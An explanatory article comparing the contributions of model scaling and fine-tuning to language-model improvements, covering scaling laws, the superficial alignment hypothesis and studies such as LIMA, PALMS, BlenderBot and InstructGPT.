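# Fine-tuning versus scaling: which improvements in large language models come from model size and which from targeted training

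## What model size, pre-training and fine-tuning each change

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and "model size" means the number of parameters. To write a reply, the program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

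Developers can improve a large language model by scaling, which means building a larger model and training it on more text, or by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, ratings or rewards chosen for a purpose. Most models in public use have had a lot of both. So when a new version gets more facts right or refuses more dangerous requests, it is not obvious which method caused the improvement. The answer may differ from one measure to the next, as Google's researchers found with their dialogue model LaMDA in 2022.

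### The two stages of training

Pre-training, the first stage, starts with the parameters at random values. At each position in a huge body of text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the true token a probability of 1. A loss of 2 means the true token typically got a probability of e⁻², or roughly one in seven.

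*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists the usual sources of pre-training text: mostly web pages from the Common Crawl archive, plus computer code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias. Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since the web also contains quizzes.

The second stage, post-training, adjusts the same parameters using far less data. For OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, *mSFT* (2026) puts post-training at 0.3 to 0.5% of all training computation. The share is larger in some newer models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes under four weeks of pre-training on 6,144 processors, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500.

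Pre-training and fine-tuning have also become less distinct. Many developers now add a stage between them that keeps the next-token objective but uses a narrower range of text. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion extra tokens, most of them mathematical, before fine-tuning it on worked problems. It then solved 21% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 6% for the same model without the extra text.

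### What scaling does to the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls as a power law. With N for the number of parameters, N₀ for a constant, and enough text that data is not the bottleneck:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a 5% reduction. Halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. Despite the small exponent, the result was influential, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), because the line stays straight over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can use cheap small models to predict how an expensive large one will turn out.

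The version in widest use adds the amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. The constants in the original paper fit poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of the paper's own charts and fitted them again:

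L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Google DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla are a good example. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which is much smaller than Gopher, to test their scaling law.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
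| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla outperforms Gopher with a quarter of the parameters because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla also does better on tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The last row of the table uses Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The rule is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³ operations and treat its budget and Chinchilla's as equal. The rule also covers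 fine-tuning on examples, where D is the number of tokens in those examples. Reflection AI's Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on any one token, so N is 23.4 billion. With 23.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

People use "scale" to mean parameters, data or compute, often without saying which. As *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out, the number of parameters times the amount of data determines the compute, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against longer training. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. Their result became the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and Schaeffer,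 Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the rule holds despite sizeable errors in the parameter counts used to derive it.

That rule minimises only the cost of training. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

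This makes published comparisons of "small" and "large" models harder to interpret than they look. If every model in a family trains on the same text, one with ten times the parameters has also used ten times the compute. If the developer instead followed the 20-token rule, the larger model has also seen ten times the text and used a hundred times the compute. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) also found that increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. The simple sum above omits this interaction and is off by several percent when size and data are badly out of balance.

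Developers still rely on these curves. Reflection AI fitted a power law to much smaller models, and the law accurately predicted the loss of the full-size Beam. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly calls such a law a local empirical model rather than a theorem. The law predicts loss, not how well a model will solve problems, let alone whether it will be honest or careful.

### Why next-token prediction does not favour safe answers

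Suppose that the same request for a dangerous recipe appears many times in the training text, and that a fraction f of the passages go on to give the recipe while the rest refuse. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the recipe. Its average loss at that point is

−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

and this is lowest when q equals f. If the two continuations are equally common, the best possible predictor gives the recipe half the time. A model that leaned towards refusing would have a higher loss, and further pre-training would push it back to one half. Making the model larger does not help here, since a better predictor comes closer to f, whatever f happens to be.

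Context affects which continuation is likely, so a good base model will usually follow a page of patient expert answers with another. Developers can also remove dangerous material before training, as Reflection AI did. Both steps change how often the model sees or expects each kind of continuation, but the training objective still rewards matching those frequencies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this goal of predicting the next token of a web page from that of following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". The web also contains plenty of bad examples, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites models that produced bomb-making instructions, racist scripts and insecure code.

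### The main kinds of fine-tuning

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. People write good replies to a range of requests, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as in pre-training. The only difference is the text, where nearly every continuation is now one the developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step, a tiny dataset compared with any pre-training corpus.

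Learning from human preferences starts from comparisons, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write a perfect one. In the OpenAI project, contractors ranked the model's own outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A variant that takes less compute skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. For safety training, as *Addition by Subtraction* explains, the preferred reply can be a refusal and the rejected one harmful text, so the model gets an explicit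 signal about what not to write, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

The third kind, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, needs no human judge for each reply. Qi and colleagues let their models attempt maths problems and gave a reward only when the final answer was correct. The model isn't shown how to reach the answer. The method suits work that a program can check, such as mathematics or code that has to pass tests. This kind of training can now be very large. Beam's training involved over 100 million attempts, and its scores were still rising with more compute when the run ended.

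### Separating the two effects

To tell the contributions apart, we need to compare a small and a large model, each before and after fine-tuning. The following test scores, out of 100, are invented.

| | Base | Tuned | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Large model | 55 | 85 | 30 |
| Size effect | 15 | 25 | |

The quantities are simple subtractions:

- Size effect = large model's score − small model's score, with the same kind of training. Here it is 55 − 40 = 15 for the base models.
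- Training effect = tuned score − base score, at the same size. Here it is 60 − 40 = 20 for the small model and 85 − 55 = 30 for the large one.
- Interaction = training effect in the large model − training effect in the small one. Here it is 30 − 20 = 10.

A positive interaction means that fine-tuning improves the larger model more than the smaller one. It also means that the share of the gain attributed to size depends on which change is made first. The score rises by 45 points from the small base model to the large tuned one. Size accounts for 15 of those points if the model is enlarged before it is tuned, and 25 if it is tuned first. The 10-point difference is the interaction, which appears only when both changes are made.

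Many comparisons test only two of the four combinations of model size and tuning, typically a small tuned model against a large base model. If the small model wins, tuning improved it by more than the extra size improved the base model. These two results alone can't establish whether the effect of tuning depends on model size.

Qi and colleagues provide a real case, though their "before" models had already been through imitation training, so the training effect is that of reinforcement learning alone. They compared models with one and four billion parameters on maths problems. When both had pre-trained on 160 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the small model's score from 12.8% to 17.5% and the large one's from 22.0% to 27.8%. The size effect before reinforcement learning was 9.2 points, and the interaction was 1.1. With 80 billion tokens each, the small model went from 12.1% to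 18.0% and the large one from 11.3% to 15.7%, giving a size effect of −0.8 and an interaction of −1.5. The interactions are too small to be given much weight, but the difference in the size effect is large. Quadrupling the parameters improved scores only when the models had pre-trained on enough text.

The choice of measurement scale can also create or hide an interaction. If fine-tuning takes a small model from 60% to 80% correct and a large one from 80% to 90%, it halves the errors in both, but subtracting the small model's gain from the large model's gives −10 points, as though tuning worked less well in the large model. Scores near the top of a test leave little room to improve, so a negative interaction there may reflect the test's upper limit more than the effect of the training.

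People who build these models tend to favour one explanation for their improvement. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, caricatures one camp as believing that "scale is all you need" and another as believing that enough post-training can fix any base model, but doubts that the work divides so neatly. Without the exaggeration, there are three views. The first is that size supplies the gains, and fine-tuning mostly makes them easier to use. The second is that targeted training supplies the gains that users notice, and can make up for a large difference in size. The third is that it depends on the measure, with size contributing more to some qualities and fine-tuning to others.

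## The case that size supplies the abilities

A model needs some chemistry to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, and some arithmetic to predict the next word of a worked sum. Pre-training therefore teaches a model knowledge and skills, and a larger model trained on more text learns more of them. Fine-tuning usually uses far less text, so it is unlikely to teach anything comparable. It mostly selects among the base model's existing abilities and puts the output in a form that suits the user. On this view, a developer who wants a more capable model should build a larger one and train it on more text.

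### Better prediction and better conversation

Google's chatbot Meena gave early support to the idea that size supplies the abilities. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, using only the next-token loss and no reward for good replies. Many chatbots of the time relied on hand-written rules or stored replies, and it was unclear whether a larger network trained on more data could converse well without them.

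The researchers scored each chatbot on its sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The SSA is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Specificity matters because a chatbot can score well on sensibleness by giving vague replies. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" got 70% for sensibleness and 0% for specificity, so its SSA was 35%.

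Workers rated replies to 1,477 fixed conversation openings and also chatted freely with each bot for 14 to 28 turns. The researchers compared these ratings with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. Meena's best was 10.2, on average about the same uncertainty as choosing evenly among ten tokens. Across versions of Meena, a straight-line fit to perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in free conversation and 94% on the fixed openings.

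| | SSA in free conversation |
|---|---|
| DialoGPT (Microsoft's chatbot) | 48% |
| Cleverbot and Mitsuku (older chatbots) | 56% |
| Meena, version with the lowest perplexity | 72% |
| Meena, after changes to how it picks replies | 79% |
| Humans | 86% |

Since training directly lowers perplexity, the researchers inferred that the human score was "potentially within reach" through better prediction alone. They also said it was unclear whether the linear trend would continue at lower perplexities.

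The result is weaker evidence for size than for prediction, because the versions of Meena differed in architecture and length of training as well as in size. The last 7 points, from 72% to 79%, came without any further training. A different way of sampling tokens added 2 points, and a rule that discarded repetitive replies added 5. Meena's training text also consisted entirely of conversations, from which the researchers had removed potentially offensive messages. Choosing the text in this way has some of the same effects as fine-tuning a general-purpose model.

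### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of this view is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, while alignment (here, fine-tuning a model to act as an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. For example, a fine-tuned model will usually answer a question instead of adding more questions.

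If that is all fine-tuning does, a few good examples should be enough. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of requests and replies, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new requests. They preferred GPT-4's reply in 57% of cases and judged LIMA's equal or better in the other 43%. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative because both assistants were built on the same base model. Workers tended to prefer LIMA, even though Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller LLaMA model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT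 gave, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model often lost track in longer chats. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that LIMA already had the ability.

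The same experiment limits what can be concluded from Meena's correlation. As LIMA was fine-tuned, its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while its replies improved. Perplexity is a good guide when comparing models trained in the same way on the same text, but it can be misleading once fine-tuning changes which continuations a model is most likely to produce. LIMA was also weaker on safety, responding safely to only 6 of 10 requests with malicious intent after training that included 13 safety examples.

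*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning. It reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 samples brought a model level with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It proposes that the ability was already in the pre-trained weights, and that pre-training therefore sets the ceiling on performance. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes further than the evidence, because bringing out an ability with a little training doesn't rule out adding new ones with much more.

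### Post-training as elicitation

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model OLMoE, accepts that pre-training supplies the raw material but thinks "superficial" is the wrong word for post-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes the process as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour in the base model. Lambert compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Lambert's team similarly raised OLMoE's average test score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged.

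Elicitation can produce large gains. For example, reinforcement learning on maths problems can turn a base model that gives short answers into one that writes out long chains of reasoning and does better on reasoning tests in general. Lambert also expects bigger base models to absorb more varied changes, which would make fine-tuning more productive as models grow.

The main objection Lambert considers is that fine-tuning teaches specific skills. In one project, maths scores kept improving as the number of worked examples grew to 14.3 million. He replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now works far better than training on millions of worked solutions.

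Two points weaken that reply. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, so a few thousand problems can involve a great deal of training. Lambert also counts the stage between pre-training and fine-tuning as post-training. That stage can add knowledge as pre-training does, so some of the gains he attributes to elicitation may be new learning. He concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

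### Measuring how much adaptation is needed

Part of the trouble is that nobody had said precisely what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed counting the bits someone has to add to a model to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the task's complexity is

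C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one, if it can use a pre-trained model.

There is no general way to find the shortest program, but it can be no longer than any program that works. The researchers built three kinds of program. The first kind contains a prompt with instructions or examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The second contains training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them. The third, which is the longest, contains extra parameters to attach to the model. For the first two kinds, the researchers used the model to compress the text. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes up −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes up 3 bits.

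The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a single image, raised it to 78.4%. The Python script takes up well over half of the smaller program, which leaves too little room for a course in arithmetic.

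Training on GSM8K examples achieved almost nothing without pre-training. The best adaptation of the smaller Olmo 3 scored 67.6% on GSM8K when it started from the pre-trained model, but only 1.1% when it started from random parameters.

Post-training then made good scores much easier to reach. To get the best scores from the smaller pre-trained Olmo 3, the researchers needed about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check. After post-training, using more than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training therefore shortened the program for these two tasks by a factor of several hundred or more.

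This fits the view that post-training makes existing abilities accessible, but information that the program once had to carry may now be in the weights, where the measure does not count it. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, including training data for both GSM8K and IFEval. Post-training also came with higher scores. SmolLM3's best result on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, although 3.2 trillion tokens of intermediate training probably explain part of that gain.

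### The best score for a given amount of pre-training

These experiments show how much of a model's ability comes from pre-training, but not how much more it would gain from a larger pre-training run. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the test results of about 7,000 models to estimate the score a developer can expect after good post-training, given the computing used to train the base model.

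Taking the highest score at each level of compute would give too much weight to flukes. One small model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a set of hard maths problems, while the next best model built on the same base got 8%. The researchers instead estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that much pre-training exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + β log₁₀ C))

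C is the pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The fit penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for falling below a model's score as for lying the same distance above it, so only about 2% of the models end up above the curve.

At 10²⁴ operations, less than twice Chinchilla's training compute, the estimated attainable scores were 83% on IFEval, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. Base models already scored close to what was attainable on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. This is roughly what we would expect if pre-training supplies the knowledge and fine-tuning helps a model use it.

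The boundary rises steadily with compute, whereas base models with more compute often score lower than those with less. This is likely because a base model's score depends partly on whether it answers in the way the test requires, which varies with its training text. Good post-training removes much of that difference. Part of the steadiness comes from the statistical method, though. A high percentile across many fine-tuned models will vary less than the scores of individual base models, and the researchers did not allow β to be negative, so their fitted curve could never fall. Curves fitted to older models provide better evidence, because they predicted the boundary for newer ones well on four of the six tests.

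Maths was the clearest exception, because newer models kept exceeding the predicted boundary. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters. On MATH it rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest, but on MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%. They concluded that post-training does not remove larger models' advantage on knowledge. This supports the case for size on knowledge and weakens it on maths, but a 13-billion-parameter model today may also have trained on far more text than an older one. The apparent ceiling in maths also depends on how scores are measured. In log-odds, the same increase in the logarithm of model size raised scores more on MATH (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47).

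### Where more fine-tuning keeps helping

LIMA judged its model mainly by which replies people preferred. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) checked whether the answers were right. It fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K. It then tested both on new GSM8K problems and asked GPT-4o to pick the better reply.

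| Fine-tuning examples | Correct answers | GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o overwhelmingly chose the answers of the model that was usually wrong, apparently because they read like a chatbot's. This casts doubt on LIMA's finding that extra examples brought no improvement, since that finding was based on helpfulness grades from ChatGPT. The answers could have become more accurate without receiving higher grades.

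Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks. On maths and multi-step questions, formatting mistakes largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes continued to fall. Scores followed a power law, growing in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. The pattern held for several model families, although it can't continue forever because scores can't exceed 100%.

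The result counts against the claim that a handful of examples is enough, but it partly supports the case for size. Models with 70 billion parameters did better than those with 7 or 8 billion when trained on the same examples. In some cases the larger models also gained more from each addition of examples, a positive interaction between size and fine-tuning.

Another experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. The researchers collected 100 news events from after the model's pre-training data ended. They trained two versions of the model on these events, the base model and one already fine-tuned to answer multi-step questions about older facts. On multi-step questions about the new events, the base model's score rose from 12% to 37%, so fine-tuning can teach new facts. The previously fine-tuned version rose from 27% to 55%, which was only a slightly larger gain (28 points against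 25). The difference was much greater when the researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt, where the base model gained 22 points and the previously fine-tuned version gained 44. Practice at reasoning therefore helped the model use facts given in the prompt more than it helped the model learn new ones.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should not require scores to level off quickly. Their 151-kilobyte program produced most of Olmo 3's improvement on GSM8K, and even much longer programs added little, so the last part of the improvement may need far more information. This is a fair defence of the idea that most of the ability comes from pre-training, but it means abandoning LIMA's suggestion that developers can stop at 1,000 examples.

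There is also evidence that fine-tuning changes more than the form of the answer. In *Represented but misread* (2026), post-training left models' internal representation of a text largely intact but made them worse at using it to answer a question, partly by changing weights in the early layers. In some models, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the answer begins.

The elicitation account can't be tested if every gain from fine-tuning counts as bringing out something latent. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) instead distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands the set of behaviours the model can reach. Imitation and reinforcement learning can each do either. Researchers can look for the difference by giving base and fine-tuned models many attempts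 at the same problem and measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

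## The case that targeted training supplies the gains users see

Chatbot users usually read the first reply rather than sampling a hundred to find a good one. Training a base model to routinely give replies as good as its best can therefore improve their experience more than adding parameters would.

The early evidence for this view comes from three projects between 2020 and 2022. In two of them, small tuned models did better than untuned models with 30 to 130 times as many parameters. In the third, training on 80 examples changed how GPT-3, OpenAI's main base model at the time, answered sensitive questions.

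### BlenderBot

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook (2020) argued that a chatbot needs examples of good conversation as well as better prediction. Meena's developers had thought that better prediction alone might allow a chatbot to match people in conversation. The Facebook team built BlenderBot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, and pre-trained it on Reddit discussions. They then fine-tuned it on about 460,000 utterances from conversations between crowd workers. Some of these workers played a character while getting to know a stranger, some listened to a person describing an emotional experience, and others discussed a topic with access to Wikipedia. The newest dataset, Blended Skill Talk, contains conversations that mix all three skills.

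Raters read a conversation with BlenderBot beside one from Meena's published logs and chose the speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. The researchers repeated the test using conversations between two people instead of Meena's.

| BlenderBot version | Chosen over Meena | Chosen over a human |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, untuned | 53% | 36% |
| 90 million, tuned | 61% | 42% |
| 2.7 billion, tuned | 75% | 49% |
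| 9.4 billion, tuned | 67% | 45% |
| 2.7 billion, tuned, no minimum length | 50% | 21% |

The tuned model with 90 million parameters scored higher in both tests than the untuned one with 2.7 billion, although nobody compared the two directly. The smaller model also beat Meena, which has 2.6 billion parameters. Size still helped, since the same tuning produced a better chatbot at 2.7 billion parameters than at 90 million. But the 9.4-billion model did worse than the 2.7-billion one, despite having lower perplexity.

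Much of the gain came from requiring replies to be at least 20 tokens long, which changed no parameters. This rule raised the average length from 9.5 tokens to 21.3. Removing it lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's result against Meena by 25 points, compared with 22 for removing the fine-tuning. Roller and colleagues think people take very short replies as a lack of interest. The untuned model barely beat Meena even with the same rule, so longer replies alone were not enough.

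Fine-tuning also made the chatbot less offensive. The crowd workers were told to avoid toxic language, and the smallest model learned to use less of it. In friendly conversations, a classifier flagged 12.1% of its replies as unsafe before tuning and 1.6% afterwards. In reply to Reddit threads, which contain more offensive text for a model to copy, the rate fell only from 17.8% to 9.5%.

### Eighty written answers

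In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI tried to change a model's behaviour with just 80 examples. They picked eight sensitive subjects, including violence, health and body image, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in line with those positions. Only ten questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed known weak spots. The other 70 covered broad topics like history and technology.

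The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on these answers. They also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to test whether good writing improves a model regardless of the writing's message.

Each model then answered 40 new questions on the sensitive subjects. Software estimated how likely a reader was to find each answer toxic, and human raters scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the intended position. The values-targeted models were consistently less toxic than the base models and matched the positions better. The control models' toxicity fell in between, so good prose helped somewhat and the chosen content helped more.

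Tuning improved the largest models most. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that a model generalizes from the 80 answers by drawing on similar text from its pre-training. This would explain how the models handled a test in which 34 of the 40 questions had no close match in the training set. It might also explain why larger models gained more, because they have learned more from their pre-training text. Solaiman and Dennison didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, PALMS partly supports the case for size as well.

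The researchers also suggested that larger models should need fewer examples, but they trained every model size on the same 80. The training caused little loss of ability. On 12 of 18 tests of skills such as arithmetic and analogies, the 175-billion-parameter model scored within 1% of its base version, and it scored within 3% on the other six.

The improvement was less consistent outside the question-and-answer format used in training. When models completed sentences about religious groups, the largest base model's top word for Muslims was "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism. After tuning, its top word was "Heterosexual", which is a new bias, and some smaller tuned models still produced words about terrorism.

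### InstructGPT

The best-known evidence for this view is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues built it by fine-tuning GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using the three steps described earlier: imitation, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

For the second step, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Every pair of replies in a ranking gives one comparison. If x is the prompt, a the preferred reply and b the rejected one, the reward model r trains to minimise

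−ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The term inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that a person prefers a to b. This probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal and 73% when a's reward is higher by 1.

In the third step, the language model tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where y is its reply, π(y | x) is the probability it now gives to that reply, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting. If training has made a reply 7.4 times as likely as before, the model loses 2β of reward, since ln 7.4 is about 2. Without such a penalty, the language model could move towards odd replies that the reward model overrates. The researchers also mixed in some ordinary next-token training on the pre-training text, which limited the loss of other abilities.

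Contractors preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has the same architecture.

The gains depended on training data that matched what users wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on tens of thousands of examples, to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks that software can mark, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

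### Giving GPT-3 a better prompt

The comparison with plain GPT-3 is not entirely fair. GPT-3 learned to continue documents, and experienced users knew that it worked better if they began the prompt with a few examples of requests and good replies. A bare instruction tests both whether a model treats its input as an instruction and whether it can do the task.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3 with a better prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before every request, and the team kept the version that the reward model scored highest. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT still beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with this prompt. The prompt did considerably narrow the gap between models of equal size. Contractors preferred the 175-billion InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but to the prompted version in only 71%.

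On the reward model's scale, a preference of 85% corresponds to a lead of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and a preference of 71% to a lead of ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90. By this rough measure, the prompt closed nearly half the gap, so about half of the apparent effect of training was available from the base model through prompting alone.

The other half of InstructGPT's advantage is harder to explain without tuning, so the benefit of tuning was real, though smaller than the headline comparison suggests. GPT-3 might have done better with more than two hours of work on its prompt, or with a separate prompt for each kind of request instead of one prefix for all of them. The test requests also came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably disadvantaged GPT-3. But the researchers ran a second test on requests that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the results were similar.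 Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had produced some of it.

### What raters can and cannot judge

A preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which raters choose one model's reply over another's. It reflects whatever raters notice, such as whether the reply follows the instruction, how clear it is and how confident it sounds, but it reflects accuracy only to the extent that they can spot mistakes. InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the request alone, and pairs of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

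The small InstructGPT did slightly worse than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yet raters preferred it to a model 100 times larger.

BlenderBot's developers also found that they could easily lead their chatbots into factual errors, but few errors appeared in the crowd workers' chats, which began with "Hi!" and stayed on light topics. A version that looked things up in Wikipedia was chosen over Meena only 61% of the time, compared with 75% for a version that didn't. Roller and colleagues concluded that they were much further from solving conversation than a 49% score against humans implied.

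In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether preference scores could diverge from ability. Developers had begun fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's replies, and several claimed to have nearly matched it. The researchers fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in the same way, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

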